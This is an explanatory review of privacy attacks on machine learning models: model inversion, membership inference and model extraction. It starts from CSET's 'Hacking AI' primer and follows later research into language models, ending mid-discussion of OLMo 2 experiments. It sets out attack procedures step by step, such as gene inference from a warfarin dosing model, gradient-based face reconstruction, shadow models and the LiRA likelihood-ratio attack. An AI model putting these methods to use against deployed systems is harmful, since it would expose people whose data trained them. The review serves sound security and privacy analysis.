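# Model inversion, membership inference and model extraction in CSET's "Hacking AI" primer

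## What the primer says about leaks from machine learning systems

Model inversion, membership inference and model extraction are three ways to get a machine learning system to reveal information its owner meant to keep private. In model inversion, an attacker uses the system to infer a hidden fact about a person, or to build a typical input for one of the system's answers, such as a face for a given name. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the system's training data. In model extraction, the attacker builds a copy of the system from its answers to queries.

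*Hacking AI* explains model inversion, membership inference and model extraction to policymakers who have to decide when a machine learning system is safe enough to use, above all in national security. Andrew Lohn wrote it as a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University that studies how new technologies affect security. CSET published it in December 2020. The primer is short and contains no mathematics. Most of its pages deal with attacks that cause mistakes. In 2019, for example, the Chinese company Tencent used a sticker on the road to make a Tesla swerve. About two pages deal with leaks, and later sections include remarks on their cost and on defence.

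### Models, training and access

The model at the centre of a machine learning system turns an input into an output. For example, it might turn a list of symptoms into a diagnosis, or a photograph into a name. The model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, from a few to hundreds of billions. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a body of example data. Lohn stresses that the system learns every pattern it can, good or bad. The primer's example is human bias, but the system can learn private facts about individuals in the same way.

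Many models return a confidence score with each answer, a number estimating how likely the answer is to be right. When Lohn gave a common image recognition model a photograph of Healy Hall, a Georgetown building, it returned "castle" with a score of 85.8 percent and "palace" with 3.17 percent. These scores are useful to customers, but also to attackers, because they carry much more information than the word "castle" alone.

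How much an attacker can do depends on access. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs to the target model and see the outputs. With white-box access, the attacker can also see the model's internal structure and parameters. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues found that Amazon and Google offered only black-box access, while the smaller company BigML offered white-box access by letting users download a model and run it themselves. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues use "white-box" more narrowly, for an attacker who also knows the training data, and "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Lohn explains the attacks without any of these terms.

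### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Cybersecurity specialists commonly divide harms into three types, and Lohn applies the same division to machine learning. An integrity attack causes the system to make mistakes. The attacker may corrupt the training data (data poisoning) or design an input that exploits a weakness in the finished model (evasion). Lohn altered the photograph of Healy Hall too slightly for a person to notice, and the same model labelled it a triceratops with a score of 99.9 percent. An availability attack slows or stops the system. A confidentiality attack extracts information about the model or its training data that should have stayed hidden.

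Integrity attacks, which cause a system to make mistakes, had drawn the most research by 2020. They shape much of the primer's general advice, so that advice does not always help prevent leaks.

### Lohn's account of the three attacks

Lohn begins with model extraction as the easiest of these attacks to understand. The attacker records the target model's inputs and outputs until there are enough to build a close copy. The owner then loses control of a model that may have been expensive to make. Lohn considers it more serious that an attacker with a copy can study the system at leisure and plan any of the other attacks in the primer. Vassilev and colleagues take the same view five years later, and treat extraction as more often a step toward other attacks than the attacker's final goal.

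To illustrate membership inference, Lohn imagines a company that trains a model on patient records and uses it to diagnose customers from their answers to questions about themselves and their symptoms. Deleting the records afterwards may not make the company safe, because the model retains traces of them. Models are often overconfident about examples from their training data. If John Doe's record was in that data and Jane Doe's was not, the model will tend to return a higher confidence score for John, even if their symptoms are similar. The attacker concludes from the higher score that John was in the data set and, according to Lohn, "thereby" learns his medical history.

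That last step goes too far. To get a score for John, the attacker has to submit John's answers, and so must already have much of his record. The attacker learns from the score that John was among the patients. This can be damaging, as in Vassilev and colleagues' example of a medical study of people with a rare disease, where presence in the data comes close to a diagnosis. But it reveals less than a medical history would, and how bad it is depends on what the data set was for.

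The primer covers model inversion last. This attack targets the model's output categories, which in a facial recognition system are people's names. The attacker uses a name to recover a face, the reverse of the system's ordinary use. The attacker starts with a randomly generated image and repeatedly makes small changes that raise the model's score for the target's name, until a face appears. Lohn points out that this doesn't involve running the model backwards, and compares it to a police sketch artist slowly building up a picture of a suspect. Other kinds of model are also open to inversion, and the primer mentions inferring someone's purchasing tendencies from a fraud detection model.

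Lohn doesn't say so explicitly, but the sketch artist is a good comparison partly because a sketch is a likeness, not a recovered photograph. Vassilev and colleagues likewise write that inversion produces images similar in meaning to those in the training set but cannot directly reconstruct the training data.

### The claims, and the evidence in the endnotes

Around these descriptions Lohn makes several claims definite enough to check. The primer has 25 endnotes, and they support the claims unevenly.

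Lohn's broadest claim is that all three attacks need only black-box access, meaning the inputs and outputs of the model or of the system around it. If so, any customer with an ordinary account is a possible attacker, and there may be no break-in for a security team to notice. But the primer's only source for inversion is *The Secret Revealer* (2019), in which Zhang, Jia and colleagues assume white-box access. Their attacker has the target model's parameters and also trains a generator of realistic faces on public photographs. Lohn's procedure of nudging a random image is closer to earlier attempts, whose results on neural networks Zhang and colleagues describe as blurry and hardly recognisable. The same paper does mention a rival black-box method that trains a second network on the target's outputs. Lohn's claim may therefore be right, but the work he cites for inversion does not establish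 it.

Lohn writes that observing a system "just a few hundred or thousand times" can be enough to determine how it works. The endnote cites Tramèr and colleagues, who needed between 650 and 4,013 queries to copy models hosted by Amazon and BigML. Their numbers fit Lohn's claim, but they come only from extraction attacks on small models of two simple kinds, logistic regression and decision trees. In the paper's simplest attack, the number of queries grows with the number of unknown parameters, so Lohn's figure should not be applied to a model with billions of them.

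Lohn also expects an attacker to find more in a model trained on five people than in one trained on millions, because each of the five has much more influence on the model's parameters. The claim has no endnote. It is plausible on average, but it doesn't address unusual records in very large data sets, which a privacy lawyer would ask about.

Among defences, Lohn sees "comparative promise" in differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a trained model reveals. The developer adds a measured amount of randomness during training, so that the result would be almost equally likely with or without a given person's record. A number written ε (epsilon) sets the limit. In the basic definition, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1 that is a change of about 11 percent, so an attacker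 can conclude very little about whether John Doe was in the data. Larger values protect less. Vassilev and colleagues report that the 2020 United States census release used ε = 19.61, which on the basic definition would allow a factor of more than 300 million. A limit that loose guarantees almost nothing by itself, and Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing trained models with attacks as well as relying on the theory.

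Lohn notes that most of the techniques reduce performance, which is why few developers used them in 2020, and that they hide an individual's contribution but not traits that a whole group shares. The endnotes here cite three studies of differential privacy from 2018 and 2019, at least two of which test it against membership inference. Lohn does not claim that it prevents inversion or extraction, though a quick reading could suggest that. Zhang and colleagues found it "of little avail" against their inversion attack and explain that it was not designed to keep the attributes in training data secret. Vassilev and colleagues add that it gives no guarantee against extraction because it protects the data, not the model. However, they count it as a protection against data reconstruction, the heading under which they discuss inversion, so the two sources differ on that attack.

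Lohn suggests defending against inversion and extraction by limiting how often customers can use the model or by deliberately making its answers less accurate, again citing Tramèr and colleagues. Lohn acknowledges that both measures have a commercial cost, since a company that earns money on every query will not want fewer queries. Vassilev and colleagues are more skeptical and warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around query limits.

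The largest gap in the primer's citations is the research on membership inference itself. Lohn describes the attack, including the part about John and Jane Doe, without an endnote, and cites research on it only in the passage on defences. The primer does not cite the 2017 paper by Reza Shokri and colleagues that brought membership inference to machine learning models, or the 2015 paper by Matt Fredrikson and colleagues that recovered faces from a recognition model. These omissions are forgivable in a primer for officials, but a reader who follows the endnotes will find only one paper on inversion, one on extraction, and a few on defending against membership inference.

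### The four findings, applied to leaks

Lohn closes with four findings for policymakers, written to cover every kind of attack.

Machine learning brings new risks, including leaks, that have to be weighed case by case against its benefits. As the diagnosis company shows, an organisation can follow older data protection practice by deleting its patient records and still expose those patients through its model. An official who counts only stored files will miss this risk.

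Lohn also finds that new defences may give only a short-term advantage. The primer describes a cat-and-mouse game in which defenders appear to be losing, but the evidence comes mainly from evasion attacks, where researchers have repeatedly broken published defences. Differential privacy is an exception, because its limit on membership inference follows from its definition and holds even against attacks not yet invented, provided the developer chose a small ε and implemented the method correctly. The primer's pessimism seems more justified for extraction and inversion, where the available defences are query limits and less precise answers.

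Lohn puts the most weight on the finding that robustness will most likely come from the design of the whole system, but this finding applies least well to leaks. In the primer's example, a car's vision model reads a stop sign with a sticker on it as a 45 mph limit. The car can still stop safely if its laser detects crossing traffic, or if it has other reasons to expect a stop sign at an intersection. But once an attacker has learned that John Doe was a patient, or has finished copying a model, the system's other components can't undo the leak. Redundancy might even make things worse, since an attacker could also look for the records in a second model trained on them. Human oversight also helps less than it does in the car, where the driver can see that something is wrong, because a query sent to extract a model may look like any other query.

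Lohn offers a system-level measure that suits leaks better, but it appears in the passage on defences and not among the findings. An organisation can keep the model on a classified server and let only cleared analysts see its outputs. This works before the disclosure, by reducing the number of people who can query the model. Far fewer people can then use it, which an intelligence agency may accept but a company that sells answers to the public cannot.

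The last finding is that the benefits of using these attacks offensively often do not outweigh the drawbacks. Lohn acknowledges the "obvious intelligence benefits" of stealing an adversary's models and learning about the data behind them. But the United States has much to lose if such attacks become normal, and restraint might help the government win over AI researchers. Lohn suggests clearer limits on attacking civilian systems and critical infrastructure. Lohn does not discuss how sabotage and spying differ here, but limits seem easier to set for sabotage, because a copied model keeps working and its owner may never know it was copied.

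### Later advice and later names

In July 2022, CSET and Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center brought together security specialists, lawyers and officials to discuss how such weaknesses fit into ordinary cybersecurity. Lohn helped organise the meeting and co-wrote the resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), with Musser and other colleagues. It covers less about how attacks work and more about what institutions should do. The participants saw no need for separate procedures for AI and preferred to extend existing ones, such as the public catalogue of known software flaws. They accepted that a "patch" for a model may require expensive retraining or may not exist.

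As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry in that catalogue about a machine learning model. It concerned a leak in which an attacker could extract a company's spam filter and use the copy to get past the original. They also say that attacks had so far happened mostly in research settings, which is a useful corrective to the primer's alarmed tone. They add that organisations have reasons not to look for attacks or disclose them, so the short record is weak evidence of safety.

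The legal discussion has implications for leaks that it does not spell out. Many provisions of the main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depend on "unauthorized access", which an attacker who queries a public service may not need. Another provision forbids causing damage, but defines damage as harm to integrity or availability. A pure confidentiality attack through a normal account could therefore fall outside both kinds of provision. Musser and colleagues nonetheless advise against amending the law for now. They argue that other laws probably cover malicious attacks already and that a new offence could easily be too broad. They would prefer the government to provide test beds and audit tools. They note that high-level standards do not specify which techniques reduce the threat of membership inference in a particular product.

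The terms have changed too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, published the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, and Lohn's endnotes cite an earlier NIST draft taxonomy. The newer taxonomy groups these attacks under "privacy" instead of "confidentiality", as researchers in the field usually do, and the heading covers secrets about the model as well as about people. Membership inference and model extraction keep their names, but model inversion becomes a form of data reconstruction. The taxonomy also adds property inference, in which the attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of people in it with a sensitive trait. This is close to the weakness Lohn noted in differential privacy, and Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers in which differential privacy failed to prevent property inference.

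The taxonomy also has a separate branch for generative models, which produce text or images instead of choosing among fixed categories. That branch includes training data extraction, in which an attacker prompts a model until it reproduces passages it was trained on. None of Lohn's three attacks is of this type.

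## Model inversion, from drug dosing to reconstructed faces

"Model inversion" covers two procedures that work differently and do different kinds of harm. In one, the attacker already knows a good deal about a person and uses the target model to infer a missing fact, such as a genetic marker. In the other, the attacker knows only the name of a category and builds an input that the model assigns to it. Mehnaz, Li and Bertino (2020), in *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models*, call these "attribute inference" and "typical instance reconstruction". Lohn explains only the second, although the primer's fraud detection example fits the first better.

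### Filling in a missing fact

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced model inversion using a model for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little warfarin can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Part of the difference is genetic, so an international consortium had trained a model to predict the dose from a patient's background, medical history and variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Researchers often keep such patient data private but publish the model. Fredrikson and colleagues asked whether someone with the model could work back from a patient's dose to the patient's genes.

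The attacker needs the patient's actual dose, some background details, the share of patients with each gene variant, and the typical size of the model's errors. The attack then has four steps:

1. Fill in the missing gene with one possible variant and run the model on the completed record.
2. Work out the fit, meaning how probable the patient's actual dose is, given the dose the model predicts.
3. Multiply the fit by the prior, the share of patients who have that variant.
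4. Repeat for every variant and guess the one with the largest result.

Suppose the missing fact is a yes or no, and the answer is "yes" for 20 percent of people. The fit is 0.9 with "yes" filled in and 0.1 with "no". The weights are then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "yes" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "no". The attacker guesses "yes", which has a probability of 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69 percent. Without the model, the best guess would have been "no".

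Fredrikson and colleagues show that if a person's features are independent of one another, no other method using the same information makes fewer wrong guesses on average than the attack. Real features are often related, and the attack may then do much worse.

For VKORC1, the attack guessed correctly up to 58 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for always guessing the most common variant. A model trained specifically to predict the gene did only about five percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, always guessing the most common variant was correct 75 percent of the time, and neither the attack nor the specially trained model could beat that. The dosing formula therefore exposed VKORC1 but not CYP2C9, and an official could not have known this from reading the formula.

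The warfarin study also tested differential privacy, but no setting both protected patients' genetic privacy and improved their treatment. At ε = 1, the attacker's advantage on VKORC1 shrank to about five points. But in simulated clinical trials, dosing models with ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times the risk under a standard starting dose that ignores genetics.

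### Survey answers

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, a 2015 paper by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, describes a new attack on decision trees that customers had published on BigML. A decision tree sorts people through a series of questions and predicts the most common outcome among the training records that followed the same path. BigML's white-box trees also showed how many training records had followed each path. The attack considers the paths that fit what the attacker knows about a person and uses these counts to give more weight to those that more training records had followed.

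One tree came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life, and the hidden answer was whether a respondent had watched an X-rated film in the past year. About 20 percent of the 16,127 respondents, or roughly 3,200 people, had. Every "yes" the white-box attack guessed was right (a precision of 100 percent), but it found only 0.7 percent of the real "yes" answers (its recall), or a little over 20 people. The black-box attack found 1 percent of the real "yes" answers, with a precision of 38.8 percent.

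The attacks would almost certainly have missed a respondent who had watched such a film. Anyone the white-box attack named could no longer plausibly deny having watched one, but someone named by the black-box attack still could, because about six in ten of the people it named had not. The attacker learned almost nothing from a guess of "no" by either attack.

Accuracy, the share of all guesses that are right, doesn't show this. Always answering "no" is right about 80 percent of the time and exposes nobody. (The paper gives 82.0 percent for always answering "no" and 80.3 percent for the white-box attack. Those figures cannot describe the same respondents, since an attack that makes no false accusations can't be less accurate than always answering "no".) Mehnaz and colleagues therefore recommend other measures, including the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for giving everyone the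 same answer and 1 for a perfect attack. For the white-box attack on the General Social Survey, it works out to about 0.07.

A second decision tree was trained on a survey about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether people had ever cheated on a partner. The white-box attack on this tree identified about a fifth of those who had, again with no false positives, and the coefficient was about 0.43. The danger varies widely between models, even with the same attack and the same kind of access.

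### Building a face from a name

An attacker can try every value of a gene with three variants, but not every possible photograph with 10,304 pixels, each of which can take any shade of grey. For faces, Fredrikson and colleagues replaced the list of candidates with a search they called MI-Face.

The search starts from a blank image, not the random one in Lohn's account. It defines a cost for any image x as

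c(x) = 1 − (the model's confidence score for the target's name, given x).

At each step the attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how the cost would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, and adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the cost. The search ends after 5,000 steps, or sooner if 100 steps bring no improvement or the cost crosses a preset threshold. (The paper's text and pseudocode differ on whether the cost must be above or below the threshold.) The attacker keeps the image with the lowest cost.

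The test used 400 black-and-white photographs of 40 people and three models. The simplest was softmax regression, in effect a neural network with no hidden layers, and the other two had one and two hidden layers. Crowd workers saw a reconstructed face beside five photographs and had to pick out the same person or say that the person wasn't there. For the simplest model they were right 75 percent of the time overall, and when the person was there they picked the right face up to 87 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right less than 20 percent of the time. The two larger networks produced fainter and blurrier faces, and workers were right less often with them.

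These results are striking for an attacker who starts with only a name and a model. However, they cover only 40 people, and choosing among five photographs is much easier than recognising a stranger in the street.

### Are inputs and outputs enough?

With white-box access, a reconstruction from the simplest model took 1.4 seconds, and the larger networks took about 11 and 21 minutes. With black-box access, the attacker has to estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and watching the score. This takes about two queries per pixel, or some 20,000 queries for a single step. The attack still worked on the simplest model, in about a minute. For the two larger networks, Fredrikson and colleagues estimated 50 to 80 days per face, which is roughly 60 to 100 million queries at their rate of 70 milliseconds each.

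Lohn's claim that an attacker needs only inputs and outputs was therefore true in principle by 2015, but the attack was hardly practical against the larger networks. Almost any limit on queries would have stopped it, and so would rounding the scores. When the simplest model reported its scores to the nearest 0.05, the black-box search no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image at all. A small change to one pixel rarely moves the score by that much, so the attacker usually sees the same number and can't tell which changes helped. Rounding makes little difference to customers and is a milder form of Lohn's advice to make a model's answers less accurate.

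Fredrikson and colleagues warned that they had not checked whether attackers could adapt to rounding, and later attackers did adapt. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that uses only the name the model returns, not its confidence scores, so rounding the scores can't stop it. Against a deep network trained on celebrity faces, the attack produced a likeness in 72.91 percent of attempts. The primer's claim on this point is now better supported than it was in 2020.

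The claim that an attacker needs "only inputs and outputs" was sound from the start for attribute inference, since the black-box attacks on the two surveys needed only two and four queries per person. But the phrase covers only access to the model, and those attackers also had to know most of the person's other answers.

### A generator trained on public faces

The search through pixels fails on deep networks because most arrangements of pixels are not faces. Zhang and colleagues, the primer's source on inversion, ran the 2015 method against three modern face recognition networks and got meaningless patterns, which the networks still labelled with the target's name. To fix this, they searched only among realistic faces.

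The attacker first collects public photographs, which need not include any of the targets, and trains two networks on them. A generator turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. A discriminator learns to tell the generator's images from real photographs, and the generator learns to fool it. The attacker then leaves both networks as they are and searches for the latent vector z that minimises

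prior loss(z) + 100 × identity loss(z).

The prior loss is high when the discriminator scores the image as unrealistic. The identity loss is the negative logarithm of the target model's confidence score for the victim's name, so it is high when the score is low. The attacker runs the search for 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points and keeps the result with the lowest identity loss. Zhang and colleagues left a black-box version to future work.

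The researchers trained the target networks on 30,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities. A separate classifier identified the right person in 28 to 46 percent of the reconstructions, depending on the network, compared with none for the 2015 method. The success rate rose to around 80 percent when the attacker also had a photograph of the victim with the middle of the face covered.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem about why models leak in this way. Let s be the sensitive part of an input, n the rest, and y the output. The theorem measures how much a model f relies on s to predict y:

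U = the average of log p_f(y | s, n) − log p_f(y | n),

where the average runs over the true distribution of s given y and n. If U is at least as large for one model as for another, the best possible attack on the first recovers s at least as well. The result follows from Bayes' rule. The attacker's best estimate of s is proportional to p_f(y | s, n) × p(s | n), and its distance from the truth (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) equals a constant minus U. The constant is the distance the attacker would face without the model. Whatever a model gains by using the sensitive feature, the attacker gains too.

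This explains the warfarin trials, where the noise that hid the gene also made the doses worse. The theorem is also consistent with the 2015 face results, where the most accurate of the three networks gave the blurriest faces. It is about the best possible attack, and the search through pixels fell far short of that on larger networks. With the generator, the more accurate networks generally leaked more.

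Zhang and colleagues also found that standard differential privacy helped little, but on narrower evidence. They could not train a useful face recognition model with differential privacy, so they tested handwritten digits instead. Their attack still extracted information at ε = 0.1, and sometimes did better there than at ε = 1. They suggest that a model prevented from learning much about single examples learns more about what the examples in a category have in common, which is what inversion recovers.

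Everyone knows what a handwritten 5 looks like, so this test shows little direct harm. But the same reasoning applies to faces. Differential privacy as used in this test hides a single training example, which in a face recognition system is one photograph among many of the same person. A developer could instead hide all of a person's photographs together, but the model could then hardly learn to recognise that person.

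### Whose secret does inversion reveal?

Some researchers deny that inversion breaches privacy. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) develop an objection that goes back to the computer scientist Frank McSherry. If training a model reveals that a visible trait goes with a genetic risk of disease, anyone can use that scientific fact to guess at the genes of people with the trait, including people whose data the developer never had. A developer can prevent this only by building a model that doesn't work on new people. Shokri and colleagues add that inversion does not produce an actual training record. Experts on differential privacy took a similar view in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, written during a 2021 dispute about the US census.

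The objection applies to most of the warfarin result. The attack predicted VKORC1 about three points more accurately for patients in the training data than for others, out of a total gain of 22 points. The rest of the gain would apply to any warfarin patient, so a patient who had refused to take part in the study would have been almost as exposed.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem does not account for the survey trees, because it concerns facts that also hold for people outside the training data. When Fredrikson and colleagues trained trees on half of the steak survey and attacked both halves, the white-box attack's precision was on average 593 times higher for people in the training half. The ratio is that large mostly because the attack did so badly on everyone else, but the gap shows that using people's answers for training exposed them. Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017) examined overfitting,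 where a model fits its training records better than new ones, as a cause of such leaks.

It is harder to judge whether reconstructing a face breaches privacy. Mehnaz and colleagues call reconstruction "a feature of good classification models", because a model that has learned what a category looks like can always be used to draw it. This seems harmless for categories such as dog breeds. But in a face recognition system each category is one person, so the reconstruction reveals what that person looks like, even though it is an average of several photographs rather than a copy of one.

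### How many reconstructions show the right person

Researchers have usually scored inversion attacks as Zhang and colleagues did, with a second classifier trained on the same private photographs. Recent attacks score above 90 percent on this test. In a paper accepted to the 2026 Findings track of CVPR, a computer vision conference, Ho and colleagues re-examined 27 combinations of attack, target model and data. They replaced the classifier with Gemini 2.0, a model that handles both images and text, and asked it whether a reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs.

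One attack's success rate fell from 91.39 to 28.37 percent. The success rate of another, whose generator was trained on artistic portraits, fell from 72.50 to 1.56 percent. No combination in the main comparison reached 80 percent. The best results came when the attacker's public photographs were from the same collection as the private ones. Against one network, the leading attack had a success rate of 79.93 percent with such photographs and 55.27 percent with faces from another source.

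Ho and colleagues explain the gap with adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a model, like Lohn's altered photograph of Healy Hall. In this case, a failed reconstruction is labeled as the target without looking like the target. Adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others trained on similar data, and the second classifier was trained on the same photographs as the first. To check this explanation, Ho and colleagues gave the second classifier failed reconstructions and ordinary photographs of strangers. It accepted 89.04 percent of the reconstructions as the target, but only 0.94 percent of the photographs.

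Gemini, the new judge, also makes mistakes. Ho and colleagues compared it with human volunteers on 215 reconstructions, after dropping 85 on which the volunteers disagreed. Gemini accepted 95.16 percent of the images that people accepted, but also 22.88 percent of those that people rejected. If those rates applied to the attack whose measured success rate fell to 28.37 percent, its true success rate would be only about 8 percent. The rates can't apply in every case, since Gemini accepted 1.56 percent of the images based on artistic portraits. The exact percentages are uncertain, but most of Gemini's known errors make attacks look more successful than they are. Lohn's statement that attackers can "eventually draw a complete picture of the face" is too strong for many of the attacks tested.

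The new scores also change how the defences rank. On the old test, retraining only a network's later layers seemed to protect better than removing some of its internal shortcuts, with attack success of 34.17 percent against 43.47 percent. By Gemini's scoring, removing shortcuts protects better, with 19.46 percent against 25.09 percent. The strongest defence on both tests alters the labels used in training so that the model's scores reveal less about each category. It cut attack success from 28.68 to 10.54 percent by Gemini's scoring and lowered the network's own accuracy from 94.86 to 92.21 percent, a much smaller loss than differential privacy caused in the warfarin trials.

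## Membership inference and the recovery of training text

Much of what model inversion reveals would also be true of people whose data the developer never had. Membership inference and training data extraction, by contrast, target particular records. A membership inference attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether the model was trained on it, while an extraction attacker tries to get the model to reproduce a record from its training data.

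Membership inference works because training lowers a model's loss on the examples it uses. The loss is the negative logarithm of the score the model gives to the right answer, so it is small when that score is high. The loss on other records falls only to the extent that they resemble the training examples. One model that Shokri and colleagues trained on Google's service sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles. It classified 99.9 percent of its training records correctly, but only 65.6 percent of new ones. Given an equal mix of training and new records, an attacker who guessed "member" whenever the model was right would be correct about 67 percent of the time.

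### Training imitations of the target

Shokri and colleagues did better by using all the confidence scores. The attacker doesn't know which records trained the target model, so the attacker builds imitations, called shadow models, whose training data is known:

1. Collect records that resemble the target's training data. An attacker who has none can alter random records until the target classifies them confidently, which took 156 queries per record on average.
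2. Train several shadow models on different samples of these records, if possible with the commercial service that trained the target.
3. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number it has never seen. Label the outputs "in" or "out".
4. Train a classifier to tell the "in" outputs from the "out" outputs.
5. Query the target with the record in question and pass its output to the classifier.

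Google and Amazon each trained target models on 10,000 shopping records. For the median purchasing style, 94 percent of the records that the attack identified as Google training data were correctly identified. The figure for Amazon's default settings was 74 percent, and the attack missed almost none of the training records for either company. A Google model that predicted the main procedure of Texas hospital patients leaked less, and the figure there was 65.7 percent. The attack failed on a model that used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. That model was almost as accurate on new people as on its training records, and its scores carried little information because it had only two possible answers.

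Rounding the scores, which stopped the 2015 inversion attack, barely weakened this attack. On a locally trained shopping model, rounding to one decimal place lowered the attack's accuracy from 92 to 89 percent. Returning only the answer, with no scores, lowered it to 66 percent. A standard penalty on large parameters, which reduces overfitting, lowered the attack's accuracy to 77 percent and raised the model's own accuracy from 66 to 72 percent.

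Much of the shadow-model procedure also turned out to be unnecessary. Yeom and colleagues reported in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) that a simple attack, which labels every record with a loss below a threshold as a member of the training set, came close to the same accuracy.

### Why average accuracy misleads

These tests used equal numbers of members and non-members, but in real attacks members seldom make up so large a share of the candidates. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are members, and an attack names 50 percent of the members (its true-positive rate) and 5 percent of the non-members (its false-positive rate). It names 5,450 people, of whom 500 are members, so about nine in ten of the people it names are not members. If half the candidates were members, about 91 percent of the people it named would be members. Overall accuracy is misleading here, as it was with the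 survey answers. The attack classifies almost 95 percent of the 100,000 candidates correctly, but naming nobody would classify 99 percent correctly.

The same arithmetic weakens the hospital results. In one of Shokri and colleagues' experiments, the attack found 95 percent of the patients in the training data with a precision of 77 percent, which implies a false-positive rate of about 28 percent. If one candidate in a hundred had been in the data, only about 3 percent of the people the attack identified as members would have been members.

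Average accuracy can also hide a serious leak. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) imagine an attack that identifies 0.1 percent of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. Its average accuracy is the same as that of a useless attack that is right 50.05 percent of the time about every user. They also tested the loss-threshold attack on an image classifier. Its overall accuracy was about 60 percent, but of the 1 percent of images it rated most likely to be members, only 48 percent were. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 percent.

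### The likelihood-ratio attack

A fixed threshold fails because some records are easy for any model. A score of 0.99 is weak evidence that a picture was in the training data if every model classifies it correctly, but strong evidence if the picture is unusual and models get it wrong unless they have trained on it. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, therefore sets a separate standard for each record.

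The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without it. Each model's score p for the right answer is converted to

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)),

which stretches out scores near 0 and 1 so that they roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models trained with the record and another to those trained without it, queries the target, and computes

Λ = (height of the "with" curve at the target's φ) / (height of the "without" curve at the same point).

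A large Λ suggests that the example was in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, LiRA with 256 shadow models identified 27.6 percent of the members on a standard set of small images in 100 categories, while Shokri and colleagues' attack identified 1.6 percent. The two attacks were much closer in average accuracy, at 82.6 and 74.5 percent, so that measure largely hides the difference.

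More recent tests have been less favourable to the attacker. Jebreel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained image classifiers with several standard measures against overfitting. On images in ten categories, LiRA's true-positive rate at 0.1 percent false positives fell from 10.3 to 2.7 percent, and the classifier's accuracy rose slightly. Starting from a model already trained on other images cut the rate to 0.5 percent. They also made the attacker set the threshold using shadow models, since a real attacker can't tune it on the target's own training data. When one candidate in a hundred was a member, the attack on the version trained against overfitting had an average precision of about 67 percent, with wide variation between targets, which is enough to justify suspicion that a person's data was used in training but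 hardly enough to prove it.

### Language models

Researchers usually measure attacks on language models by AUC, the area under the curve of true positives against false positives. AUC is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. AUC is also an average, so it has the faults just described, but it is useful for showing whether there is any signal.

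Membership inference often seemed to reveal almost nothing about the original training data of language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that attacks barely beat guessing on models of up to 12 billion parameters. Earlier successes had often come from a flaw in the tests, which used old articles as members and new ones as non-members. Articles from different years differ in style and subject, so the two groups could be told apart without using the language model at all. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, describe a simple word-counting classifier that did this, identifying 94.7 percent of the members at 5 percent false positives.

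Wang and colleagues fixed this by stopping partway through training. Because training text is shuffled, passages from before and after that point differ only in whether the model has seen them. Against models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better detector, with average AUC gains of up to 3.5 percent, but tests it partly on the kind of benchmark that Wang and colleagues criticise.

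Those attacks used little compute, and a stronger one might have succeeded. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training more than 4,000 language models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and running LiRA with 128 shadow models for each target. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models trained once on an amount of text suited to their size, as developers commonly do. The AUC was 0.699 for a model of 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Few attackers have the computing power to achieve even this, since they would have to train a language model 128 times.

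Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, gave the attacker a still greater advantage. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo 2 language models and the order in which it is used. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter version, a stage of 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and added one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The institute's own model, trained on the same data except for these documents, showed how the model would have behaved without them.

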